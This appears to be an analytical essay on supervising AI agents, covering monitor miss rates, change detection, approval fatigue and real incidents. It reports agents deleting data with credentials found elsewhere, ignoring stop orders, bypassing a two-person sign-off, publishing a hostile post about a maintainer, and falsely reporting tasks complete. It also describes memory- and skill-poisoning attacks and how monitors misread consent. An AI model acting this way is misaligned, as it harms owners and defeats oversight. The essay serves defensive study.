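Products often combine triggers with a judge. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, certain events send an action to a separate reviewing agent. These include a blocked network request, a file edit outside the permitted folders and a visit to a new website (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

An alert to the owner needs the least software. For instance, a bank can text its customer about every payment. The alert should go somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent that can delete email can delete an emailed warning.

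### Pausing the agent or only reporting

A pausing monitor holds each action until it reaches a decision, so an action it catches does no harm. A reporting monitor lets the action go ahead and sends an alarm. The damage can then continue until somebody reads the alarm and stops the agent. If the agent deletes 20 messages a minute and the owner sleeps for six hours after the alarm, the delay adds 7,200 deletions. Mohammadi's delayed circuit breaker failed for the same reason.

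Pausing the agent on a false alarm delays legitimate work. Auto mode reduces these delays by returning each refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the run.

False alarms can outnumber real ones even when a monitor is accurate. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 83% of those and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags about eight harmful ones and 40 harmless ones, so only one alarm in six is real. The agent can retry the 40 harmless actions without much trouble, but an owner who gets 40 pointless alerts will probably stop reading them.

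### How long detection takes

Some faults show only in a series of actions, none of which is suspicious enough on its own to block. The detection delay is the number of actions between the start of the fault and the alarm. The standard tool for keeping it short is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which came from industrial quality control. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou et al., 2021) sets out the theory.

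For an action x, let f₀(x) be its probability when the agent works normally and f₁(x) its probability during a fault. The action's score is

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

The score is positive if the action is more typical of a fault and negative if it is more typical of normal work. The monitor keeps a running total, starting from zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The detector raises the alarm when the running total W reaches a threshold b. W can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't push it low enough to hide a later fault.

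Suppose 10% of an agent's messages normally go to new recipients, but 50% do during a fault. A message to a new recipient scores ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61, and a message to a known contact scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. The running total of these scores keeps dropping back to zero in normal work, but during a fault it rises by an average of 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 per message.

This average rise is the information that each action carries about the fault. It is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(f₁‖f₀), and its unit is the nat. If the owner wants an average of at least γ actions between false alarms, a threshold of b = ln γ guarantees it, as *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes in applying the test to a model's reasoning. The total has to climb to ln γ at a rate of D(f₁‖f₀) per action, so when false alarms are rare,

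average delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

With one false alarm per 10,000 actions and about 0.5 nats per action, the detection delay is 9.21 / 0.5, or about 18 actions. An agent that deletes 20 messages a minute would delete 18 in under a minute. At the same false alarm rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would trigger a false alarm about every 50 days. Xie and colleagues report that, as false alarms become rarer, no other test with the same false alarm rate can have an appreciably shorter worst-case delay.

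Because the delay grows logarithmically, making false alarms rarer adds little to it. Reducing them to one per million actions raises the delay only from 18 actions to 28. Weaker evidence lengthens the delay much more. If each action carried 0.05 nats instead of 0.5, the delay at the original false alarm rate would be 184 actions.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula doesn't help with a single sudden leak. If the agent emails the tax folder to a stranger, the harm is complete after one action, which adds 1.61 to a total that must reach 9.21 to set off the alarm. For one action to set it off from zero, that action would have to be 10,000 times as likely during a fault as in normal work.

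For a single leak, the Shewhart chart is the better test. It compares each action's score with a threshold and ignores earlier actions. Xie and colleagues note that, for a given rate of false alarms, it gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens. It still has to pause the action, because a report would arrive after the email was sent. It also needs stronger evidence than a new recipient, because one in ten normal messages goes to one. A tax document going to a new recipient is much rarer.

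The test also requires a description of what a fault looks like. Past mistakes give some idea, but an attacker who controls the agent can choose actions that resemble normal work. The information per action then approaches zero, and the detection delay grows without limit. If the monitor's baseline comes from the agent's own history, a fault present from the first day will look normal. Consecutive actions also tend to resemble each other, so the tenth deletion in a row provides less new information than the first.

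Real detectors can fall well short of the formula even without an attacker. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tried to detect when a language model starts making things up. Delay was measured in tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. A trained detector with a CUSUM total caught only 24% of cases, with a delay of 11.5 tokens in those. Counting the misses, the delays were 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the gap came about because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information in its inputs.

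A runaway mail agent's burst of deletions is probably easier to spot than made-up text. But if a mail monitor fell short by the same factor of nine, the 18 actions would become about 160, not counting the faults it missed. The 0.5 nats is also an assumption, and an owner would need records of both normal work and faults to measure it.

### How often monitors miss

The best measurements of monitors that pause an agent come from coding agents. OpenAI's figures are in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) updates the earlier results for auto mode. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the independent test in the last row.

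| Monitor | Harmful actions in the test | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of the agent overstepping | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of the agent overstepping | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, independent test | 142 actions beyond ambiguous permissions | 81% | 19.8% |

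The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because the agent had really attempted these actions. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The 0.9% is the share of requests that Auto-review refused even though OpenAI's users had approved them.

The independent test was designed to be hard, with targets the agent was allowed to touch placed right next to targets it wasn't. Auto mode also lets some actions through without review, such as edits inside the project folder. But even among the kinds of actions the judge does review, it missed 70.3%. The 17% and 81% miss rates can both be right, because the rate depends heavily on how clear the user's permission was.

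Anthropic found the same weakness in its own judge. In most of the cases the judge missed, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to some code), the judge took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A mail agent's monitor would likewise have to decide what a user who says "Clear out the old newsletters" has agreed to.

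The monitor's misses aren't independent, which affects the damage estimate. If they were, an agent that attempted only harmful actions would get fewer than one through, on average, before three refusals in a row stopped it. But a monitor that interprets "clear out" as consent to delete the first message will probably allow the next 5,000 deletions too. It is safer to treat a 17% miss rate as a 17% chance that the monitor doesn't stop a fault at all. Under that assumption, the monitor reduces the expected loss by 83% but doesn't change the worst case.

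A miss rate also counts a trivial miss the same as a disastrous one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would have a good average.

Developers can improve a monitor by testing it against attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks on auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the judge against them. Across those attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

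Anthropic's results on prompt injection look better still, but they are weak evidence about the monitor. Anthropic commissioned a test with 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and no attack succeeded against three of its models with auto mode on. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models with no monitor at all, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asks for more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second package, which then steals data. He doesn't see how any monitor of this kind could catch that, and would still rather keep harmful tools and data out of the agent's reach.

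### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the owner decides whether it may continue. In principle, the owner is the best monitor available, because nobody knows better what the owner wants. But prompts work only if the owner reads them, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. *ScopeJudge* (2026) compares this to computer security warnings, most of which users click through.

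Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are for safe actions, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. For better evidence, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

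The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so an owner asked to approve a $900 payment would presumably do better. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. Still, auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed, and these weaknesses alone can't explain so large a gap. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, reviewers like these would leave the probability that a failure turns into harm at 0.86.

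Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model did the grading and users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

Users also respond to permission prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues describe OpenAI users who allowed every command that begins with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything.

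The makers have responded by asking users for approval less often. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720, and only three of the seven refusals led to a question to the user. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. By 12 November, it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), though unattended runs still started in manual mode. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps, so the change now affects people who don't write code.

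Users who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were also mostly at their desks, with the agent's work in front of them.

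An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Stopping to ask helps only when the agent can recognize that it is likely to fail, and Rabanser and colleagues single out this ability as needing urgent work.

### Putting a time limit on the window

A monitor can miss a faulty action and an owner can approve one, so it is worth having a limit that stops the agent even if nobody has noticed a problem.

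An expiring credential is a login that stops working after a set time. If the owner gives the agent access to the mailbox for one hour, the mail service refuses the agent's calls after that, even if the agent is still running and a stop command has failed. But many services also issue a longer-lasting credential that lets software renew the first one automatically. If the agent has both, an hourly expiry limits a thief who has copied only the short-lived credential, but not the agent. The owner needs access that ends with the task, or at bedtime, and that only the owner can renew.

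A check-in rule halts the agent unless the owner confirms at regular intervals that it may continue. Software outside the model has to enforce the rule. If the owner must check in every four hours and always spots a fault, no window lasts longer than four hours, and a fault that starts at a random moment runs for two hours on average. Adding a rate limit also caps what the agent can do in that time. With the token bucket from earlier, which holds ten tokens and refills at six an hour, the agent can send at most 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 messages between check-ins. If each message does $10 of damage, the total is at most $340.

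The drawback is that an agent with a four-hour rule stops halfway through an eight-hour night. An owner who wants it to work until morning has to accept an eight-hour window, which amounts to 58 messages.

Owners can come to answer check-ins by reflex, just as they do approval requests. If the owner had only a 13.6% chance of spotting the fault at each check-in, as the testers did with their dangerous command, spotting it would take more than seven check-ins on average, and the window would last over a day. A check-in should therefore show the owner something worth reading, such as the number of messages to strangers, the permanent deletions and the money spent since the last one. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste, but people seem to read one full summary more carefully than each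 of many small requests.

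## Whether people notice in time and can stop the agent

A check-in limits the damage only if the owner notices that something is wrong and can then stop the agent. Some people trust owners to do both, so they would give an agent broad access as long as somebody supervises it. Others expect the harm to be complete before anyone can react, so they want permissions and caps in place beforehand. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, which supports setting limits, but they were deciding before the commands ran. Most of the evidence on how well people respond once a fault has started comes from real incidents.

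### A study of 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study, collects 695 of these incidents. The researchers started with 3,754 records from two public catalogues, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and "agent" or "bot" in the title. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. After checking the news reports behind each one, they dropped 255 because the system wasn't an agent, no harm had occurred, or the failure hadn't arisen between the agent and people.

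The researchers sorted the rest into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count under several. They also rated the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each step, and high if the agent took the lead while the person only delegated, approved or observed. Two researchers coded a fifth of the incidents independently and mostly agreed. The agent had high autonomy in 242 of the 695 incidents.

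Four of the 12 kinds concern what happens after something has gone wrong.

| Kind of failure | All incidents | High autonomy | Low autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected: nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 38 | 114 |
| No timely intervention: people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it taking effect | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Failed intervention: somebody tried to stop the system or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 | 25 |
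| No effective repair: the people affected couldn't undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 | 22 |

An alert can help people notice a failure they would otherwise miss, but it can't help them stop the agent if the agent finishes before anyone can respond. At one financial services firm, an agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. No approval step came before the export, and the log entry appeared only after the data had left.

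A journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues argue that such failures depend less on the model than on how much the agent does before a person is next involved. Given the same request, the same model would have returned a list of prices if it could only report back.

### Why the counts are not rates

People had no time to step in during 54 of the 242 catalogued failures (22%), but that share may not hold for autonomous agents' failures in general. The 242 are only the failures that reached a public catalogue, and nobody knows how many others there were, or how many tasks went well. The catalogues probably over-represent severe harm, consumer products and stories in the English-language press.

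The records lack two kinds of cases that matter especially for the argument about supervision. Errors that nobody ever noticed are missing, so the 152 undetected failures include only those that somebody found later, which makes people look better at noticing errors than they are. Cases where supervision worked are also missing, because an owner who stops an agent at its second wrong email has little for a journalist to report, and the study excluded cases without actual harm anyway. As a result, people look worse at stopping agents than they are. The records don't show which effect is larger.

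The search also missed some cases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it hadn't picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests it missed about 230 in all. None of the 23 required adding a new kind of failure to the list, so the list is more reliable than the numbers.

The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so part of the difference between high and low autonomy may be a difference between newer and older products. The study also counts chatbots, smart speakers and Tesla's Autopilot as agents, so even the 242 are not all assistants with access to somebody's accounts. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions about frequency, but they note that the 54 out of 60 fits their explanation. That seems fair, since an agent that acts without waiting for a person leaves people less time to notice and stop it.

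### The deleted inbox

The best-known failed attempt to stop an agent happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. She asked her OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this routine had worked for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting mail without asking.

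Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, also called context compression, in which the runtime shortens the older text in a long task. She says this removed her instruction to wait.

Suppose a model can hold 200,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox with 100 emails uses a quarter of the space, so compression never happens, however many weeks the test runs. An inbox with thousands of emails fills the space after about 400 of them, and the owner's instruction is among the oldest text. If the toy inbox was small enough, Yue's weeks of success were no evidence that this fault was rare. The rule that n clean days put the failure rate below about 3/n assumes that the fault could have occurred on any of those days.

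OpenClaw has some protection against this. Shapira explains that the software prompts the agent to save important information to its memory files before compression, and adds a set of instruction files to the model's input at every turn. A rule in one of those instruction files should survive compression, but the model can still fail to follow it, and the agent can edit the files itself.

Yue isn't certain of the cause. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in the agent's instruction files, and she wrote that she might have missed something.

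She noticed while the agent was still deleting her emails. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* describes screenshots in which she repeatedly tells the agent to stop and it carries on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She ran to the Mac mini running the agent and killed all its processes, which ended the deletions.

The press accounts don't establish why her messages failed. One likely reason is that typing a stop message into the chat only gives the model more text to process, while killing the processes shuts down the software that carries out the model's tool calls. Other systems have also failed to stop. In 2017, a German man could not use his phone to turn off an Alexa speaker that was playing loud music in his empty flat at 2 a.m. It stopped only when the police went in and unplugged it. In December 2025, a user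 of the coding agent Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands.

How much Yue lost is unclear. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. Hindustan Times quotes the agent as writing that it "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails". Archived mail still exists, and mail services usually keep trashed mail for a while, so the permanent loss may have been smaller.

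Yue was awake, watching, and an expert in the field, so few owners would have noticed sooner. The exposure window stayed open because the stop orders didn't work. It would have been longer for an owner with the same agent who couldn't get to a computer quickly.

### When one action does all the damage

Yue's agent was deleting many messages, so stopping it late still saved the ones it hadn't reached. In other cases, nothing was left to save by the time anyone could act.

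Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an April incident at his company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem during a routine task. It found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. PocketOS had created the credential for managing web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, a single call removed the live database and its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

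Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the agent had already finished. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. By then Crane had spent a day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and calendars.

The investor Nick Davidov lost his family's photographs in a similar way. He had asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and agreed when it asked to delete some temporary Office files, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*. While reorganising the photos, it also deleted a folder with 15 years of them. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the command bypassed the computer's Trash. Davidov recovered the photos through an iCloud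 feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days.

Davidov hadn't approved the deletion that did the damage. He reasonably agreed to what he was asked, but the agent also ran a command that the question didn't mention. An approval prompt protects the owner only if it shows the action that will run, and only if every harmful action triggers a prompt.

Noticing within minutes did not prevent either deletion. It may have helped with recovery, because the period for restoring files can expire before an owner returns from a long holiday and discovers the loss.

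Instinct also needed only one action to send the unapproved email from Katie Jacobs Stanton's account. The email had already gone out when she objected, so disconnecting her mail could only prevent another.

### When the person who notices can't stop the agent

The person who notices the harm may have no control over the agent. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. PC Gamer reports that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the task was reserved for human contributors. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026).

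*Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Shambaugh's own summary, in which he says the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code. He learned of the post from the agent's link, but he didn't know who owned the agent, so he couldn't ask the owner to switch it off.

The operator later came forward anonymously. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later post at Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack on him and did not explain why.

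It is uncertain whether the agent acted alone, and the anonymous operator's account is not enough to settle it. A reader commenting on Schneier's page pointed out that nobody can know without seeing the agent's instructions. If the operator told the agent to write the post, the case is not evidence about supervision, because the supervisor wanted the result.

Press coverage of the case also needs to be read with care. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that Ars Technica's article about the agent's misconduct attributed quotations to him that he never said. The magazine, which had not caught the error before publication, admitted that AI had fabricated them.

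Claire Vo, by contrast, did have a control, and it worked as labelled. Disconnecting Instinct from her Google account stopped the supply of new mail, but the agent could still summarise the emails it had already copied. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns* reports that the company also claims, in its terms, a perpetual licence to train AI models on users' material, which presumably outlasts the connection.

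### The cases compared

An asterisk marks a case that rests mainly on one person's word, in some cases with screenshots.

| Case and action | Speed | Who noticed | Time to notice | How it stopped | What was recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox*: more than 200 emails deleted or archived | Not reported | Yue | Noticed during the deletions | She killed the processes after her messages failed | Unclear |
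| PocketOS: database and backups deleted | Nine seconds, in one call | Crane, the founder | Ten minutes at most | The action was already complete | Apparently everything, more than 30 hours later |
| Davidov's photos*: folder covering 15 years deleted | One command | Davidov, when the agent told him | A few minutes | The action was already complete | The photos, through iCloud |
| Shambaugh: hostile blog post published | Within eight hours of the rejection | Shambaugh, when the agent sent a link | Not reported | The operator left the agent running for six more days | Nothing reported |
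| Stanton's account*: one email sent without approval | One message | Stanton | Not reported | She disconnected her mail afterwards | Nothing reported; the email was innocuous |
| Vo's mail*: stored emails summarised after disconnection | Three hours after she disconnected | Vo, when the summary arrived | On reading the summary | Disconnection did not stop it | Nothing reported |

The evidence for the two cases without an asterisk also has weak points. Railway's recovery of the data confirms that PocketOS lost it, but the nine seconds and the ten minutes are Crane's figures. Shambaugh's dispute took place in public, but the eight hours come from an opinion column in Mint (2026).

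Davidov, Shambaugh and Vo all found out because the agent told them or sent them something. If it hadn't, each of them would have taken longer to find out. People also noticed quickly partly because they were awake. Yue was watching her agent, and Crane's database disappeared on a Friday afternoon. A problem that someone notices within ten minutes in the afternoon could easily go unnoticed for seven hours if it starts at midnight.

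### What an agent's own report is worth

An owner checking an agent's overnight work will probably start with the agent's summary, but has good reason to check further. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes several cases in which an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted it.

In one case, Shapira emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she pressed it, Ash reset its own mail program, announced that the account reset was complete and claimed that the secret was gone. Ash's owner checked the mail provider's website and found the email still there. The reset had only cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, and the owner had to restore that access by hand.

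The reset command did run, but Ash was wrong about what it had achieved. A model writes its report from the same information that guided its actions, so if it has confused the copy of the mail on its machine with the mailbox at the provider, the same mistake will appear in its report.

An agent can also say a job is finished while something it started is still running. A researcher asked Ash to watch a file for changes. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and declared "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly replied that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to kill later, but it left the existing ones running. An owner who believed the "Setup Complete!" message would have stopped watching while the scripts were still running.

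Even an honest agent may give an incomplete list. A researcher asked another agent for every email from the past 12 hours, and it listed six. When the researcher told it to check again, it listed 18. An owner who asks in the morning which messages went out overnight could also get an incomplete answer.

By default, OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and suppresses the agent's reply if it finds nothing that needs attention. An owner who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether all is well or the agent has failed to recognise a fault.

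The more often an agent reports success after failing, the less its reports should reassure its owner. Suppose 5% of tasks fail, and the agent reports success after every task that worked and half of those that didn't. Among 1,000 tasks, it reports success 975 times, and 25 of those reports are false. A task reported as successful therefore has about a 2.6% chance of having failed, compared with 5% for all tasks. Nobody has measured how often personal agents report success after a failure. Shapira and her co-authors were looking for vulnerabilities, and they say they did not try to estimate failure rates.

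Agents sometimes report their own mistakes. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* describes a screenshot in which Claude Cowork told Davidov that it had "made a mistake while reorganizing the photos" and named the command responsible. Such admissions are worth checking, because a check takes a minute and ignoring a true one can be very harmful. But an agent that admits some mistakes won't necessarily admit them all.

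An agent's explanation of why it made a mistake is weaker evidence than its admission that it made one. Crane treats his agent's written list of the rules it broke as a confession, but the agent wrote it after he asked for an explanation, and it may be a plausible reconstruction. The problem is clearer with Yue's agent. When she reminded it of her instruction and asked whether it remembered, it answered, "Yes, I remember." By her own diagnosis, it had lost the instruction before it deleted anything. Her question contained the instruction, so the agent could have given that answer whether or not it had remembered.

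The agent also promised Yue that it wouldn't happen again, because it had saved to its memory a rule about getting approval. This rule was another instruction to the model, like the one that had already failed.

To check what an agent did, the owner needs a record that the agent didn't write and can't change, such as the bank's list of payments or a service's activity log. Ash's owner found the undeleted email on the mail provider's website.

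People can misread an agent as well. In another episode, the owner of two agents saw them replying to each other in what looked like an endless loop, panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. Researchers then set up a real loop on purpose, which lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. At fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, it was probably too slow for an alarm based on speed to catch.

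### Whether better alerts and stop controls would have been enough

A defender of supervision can reply, with some justification, that these incidents came from bad controls rather than inattentive people, and that the controls are improving. Claude now asks for approval by default before sending Gmail messages, although on business plans the account's owner can let members turn this off, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. Mistral AI says that its assistant, Vibe, sends an email only after the user has approved the recipients, subject and body. According to the AI Incident Database, Instinct's operator says it has made changes to prevent some actions. Railway has broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

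The reply works best for Yue. She had noticed the fault and only needed a stop button on her phone that acted on the software instead of sending a message to the model. To see how much such a button is worth, let M be the number of harmful actions the agent would complete if nobody intervened, and N the number it completes before the effective stop. If all the actions do equal harm, the stop prevents this share of the damage:

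1 − N/M

Suppose Yue's agent would have deleted 5,000 emails and she stopped it after 200. Then running to her computer prevented 96% of the damage. A button that worked after 20 deletions would have saved another 180 emails, raising that to 99.6%. Even slow supervision can therefore be valuable when the harm builds up in small steps.

At PocketOS, M was 1. The agent completed its only harmful action before anybody knew, so N was also 1, and no stop control could have prevented the harm. The same is true of Davidov's photos and Stanton's email. Alerts would have helped little in the two deletion cases, because both owners knew within minutes. In the Shambaugh case, an alert might have told the operator about the post sooner, but the operator left the agent running for six days afterwards and may not have acted on an alert.

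A control that holds an action before it takes effect could have helped in all of these cases. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and for credentials that allow only certain operations. He adds that written instructions to the model can't be the only layer of safety. So the argument for better controls is mostly right, but for harm done in a single action, the better controls are limits set beforehand, which the critics of supervision were asking for.

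Wang and colleagues list several ways an approval step can still fail. The agent can skip the step, the step can be missing for the one operation that matters, or people can approve everything. The agent can also inherit the authority of the person the step was meant to check. Amazon's coding agent Kiro did this in December 2025, when it took over an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must sign off on changes. It then deleted and rebuilt a system, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

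More alerts may not keep people attentive. In 2016, a Tesla driver died when his car, on Autopilot, drove under a lorry. During the 37 minutes Autopilot was on, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system regularly for months and may have learned to ignore the warnings after many uneventful trips. One fatal trip can't show how most drivers behave, and driving is not like supervising an agent that manages a mailbox, but he had far more at stake than the mailbox's owner would.

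An owner estimating damage should therefore treat large single actions and long runs of small ones separately. If a single action could do serious harm, such as emptying a folder or sending a confidential file, the estimate should include the full loss, with no reduction for supervision after the fact. Supervision can lower the estimate for a run of small actions, but the estimate has to cover the time it takes to reach a control that works as well as the time it takes to notice the problem.

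The owner can measure in advance how long the agent keeps working after being told to stop. They could give it a long, harmless job, such as labelling old newsletters, then use only a phone to order it to stop and count the labels it adds afterwards. If it keeps adding labels, the owner has learned, without risking real email, that an order from a phone may not stop the agent in time, as Yue found with her real inbox.

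## Whether messages and leaked data can be counted or undone

Action budgets are based on the assumption that harm adds up, so half as many actions should do about half as much damage. This is roughly true of purchases. Critics argue that a single email or leaked file can cause most of the loss and can't be taken back. If so, the number of messages is a poor guide to the damage, and a cap of ten does little if the first message does the harm. The owner also can't subtract much from the damage estimate for recovery.

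### When one message carries most of the loss

Suppose each unwanted message costs the owner $1 in embarrassment, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a confidential file and costing $10,000 instead. The table compares a night of 100 messages with a night of 50.

| | 100 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one costly message | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Expected loss | $1,100 | $550 |
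| 95% quantile of the loss | $10,099 | $50 |
| Loss if exactly one costly message goes out | $10,099 | $10,049 |

The lower cap is worth having because it halves the expected loss. But if a costly message goes out, the owner's loss is only $50 (0.5%) smaller. The 95% quantile falls to $50 only because the chance of a costly message is now just below 5%. Charging messages to a budget at a quantile has the same flaw.

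Severity is heavy-tailed when a few rare actions account for most of the total loss. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an action costs more than x is

P(S > x) = (x₀ / x)^α

for any x above the minimum loss x₀. The smaller α is, the heavier the tail. At α = 1.1, the costliest 1% of messages account for about two-thirds of the expected loss. At α = 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite. No owner can lose an infinite amount, so the model fails at the extreme, but it shows why an average from past losses can be so unreliable. In the $10,000 example, a record of 500 messages has a 61% chance of containing no costly one. The owner would then put the average loss at $1 a message, when it is really about $11.

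The numbers in this example are invented, and it understates the risk by assuming that the harmful message comes at random. An outsider who controls the agent can send the most valuable file first, in which case even a cap of one message is too high.

### Attacks on a live agent

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) tested actions of this kind on a working OpenClaw agent. The agent ran on a Mac mini with access to a Gmail account, files and the payment service Stripe. Stripe was in test mode and every email went to an address the researchers controlled, so the attacks could be carried out on a real system without harming anyone.

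Half of the 12 scenarios were leaks. In one, the agent sent a psychiatric evaluation to someone with no right to it, and in others it sent a passport scan, confidential work emails or the owner's approximate location. The other half were actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as sending a forged contract termination from the owner's address, permanently deleting all recent mail, or refunding every recent customer.

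Most attacks had two stages. The attacker first planted something in the files the agent keeps between sessions, and a harmless-sounding request in a later session triggered the harm. For example, the attacker got the agent to record in its memory that the owner regularly issues refunds. When a later message asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent refunded the customers without checking. Without the false memory, it had asked for confirmation.

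The researchers tried three routes: the agent's memory; its profile of the owner and its rules of behaviour; and its skills, which are add-ons that can include programs. The table shows how often the harmful action succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Route | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
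| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Profile and rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

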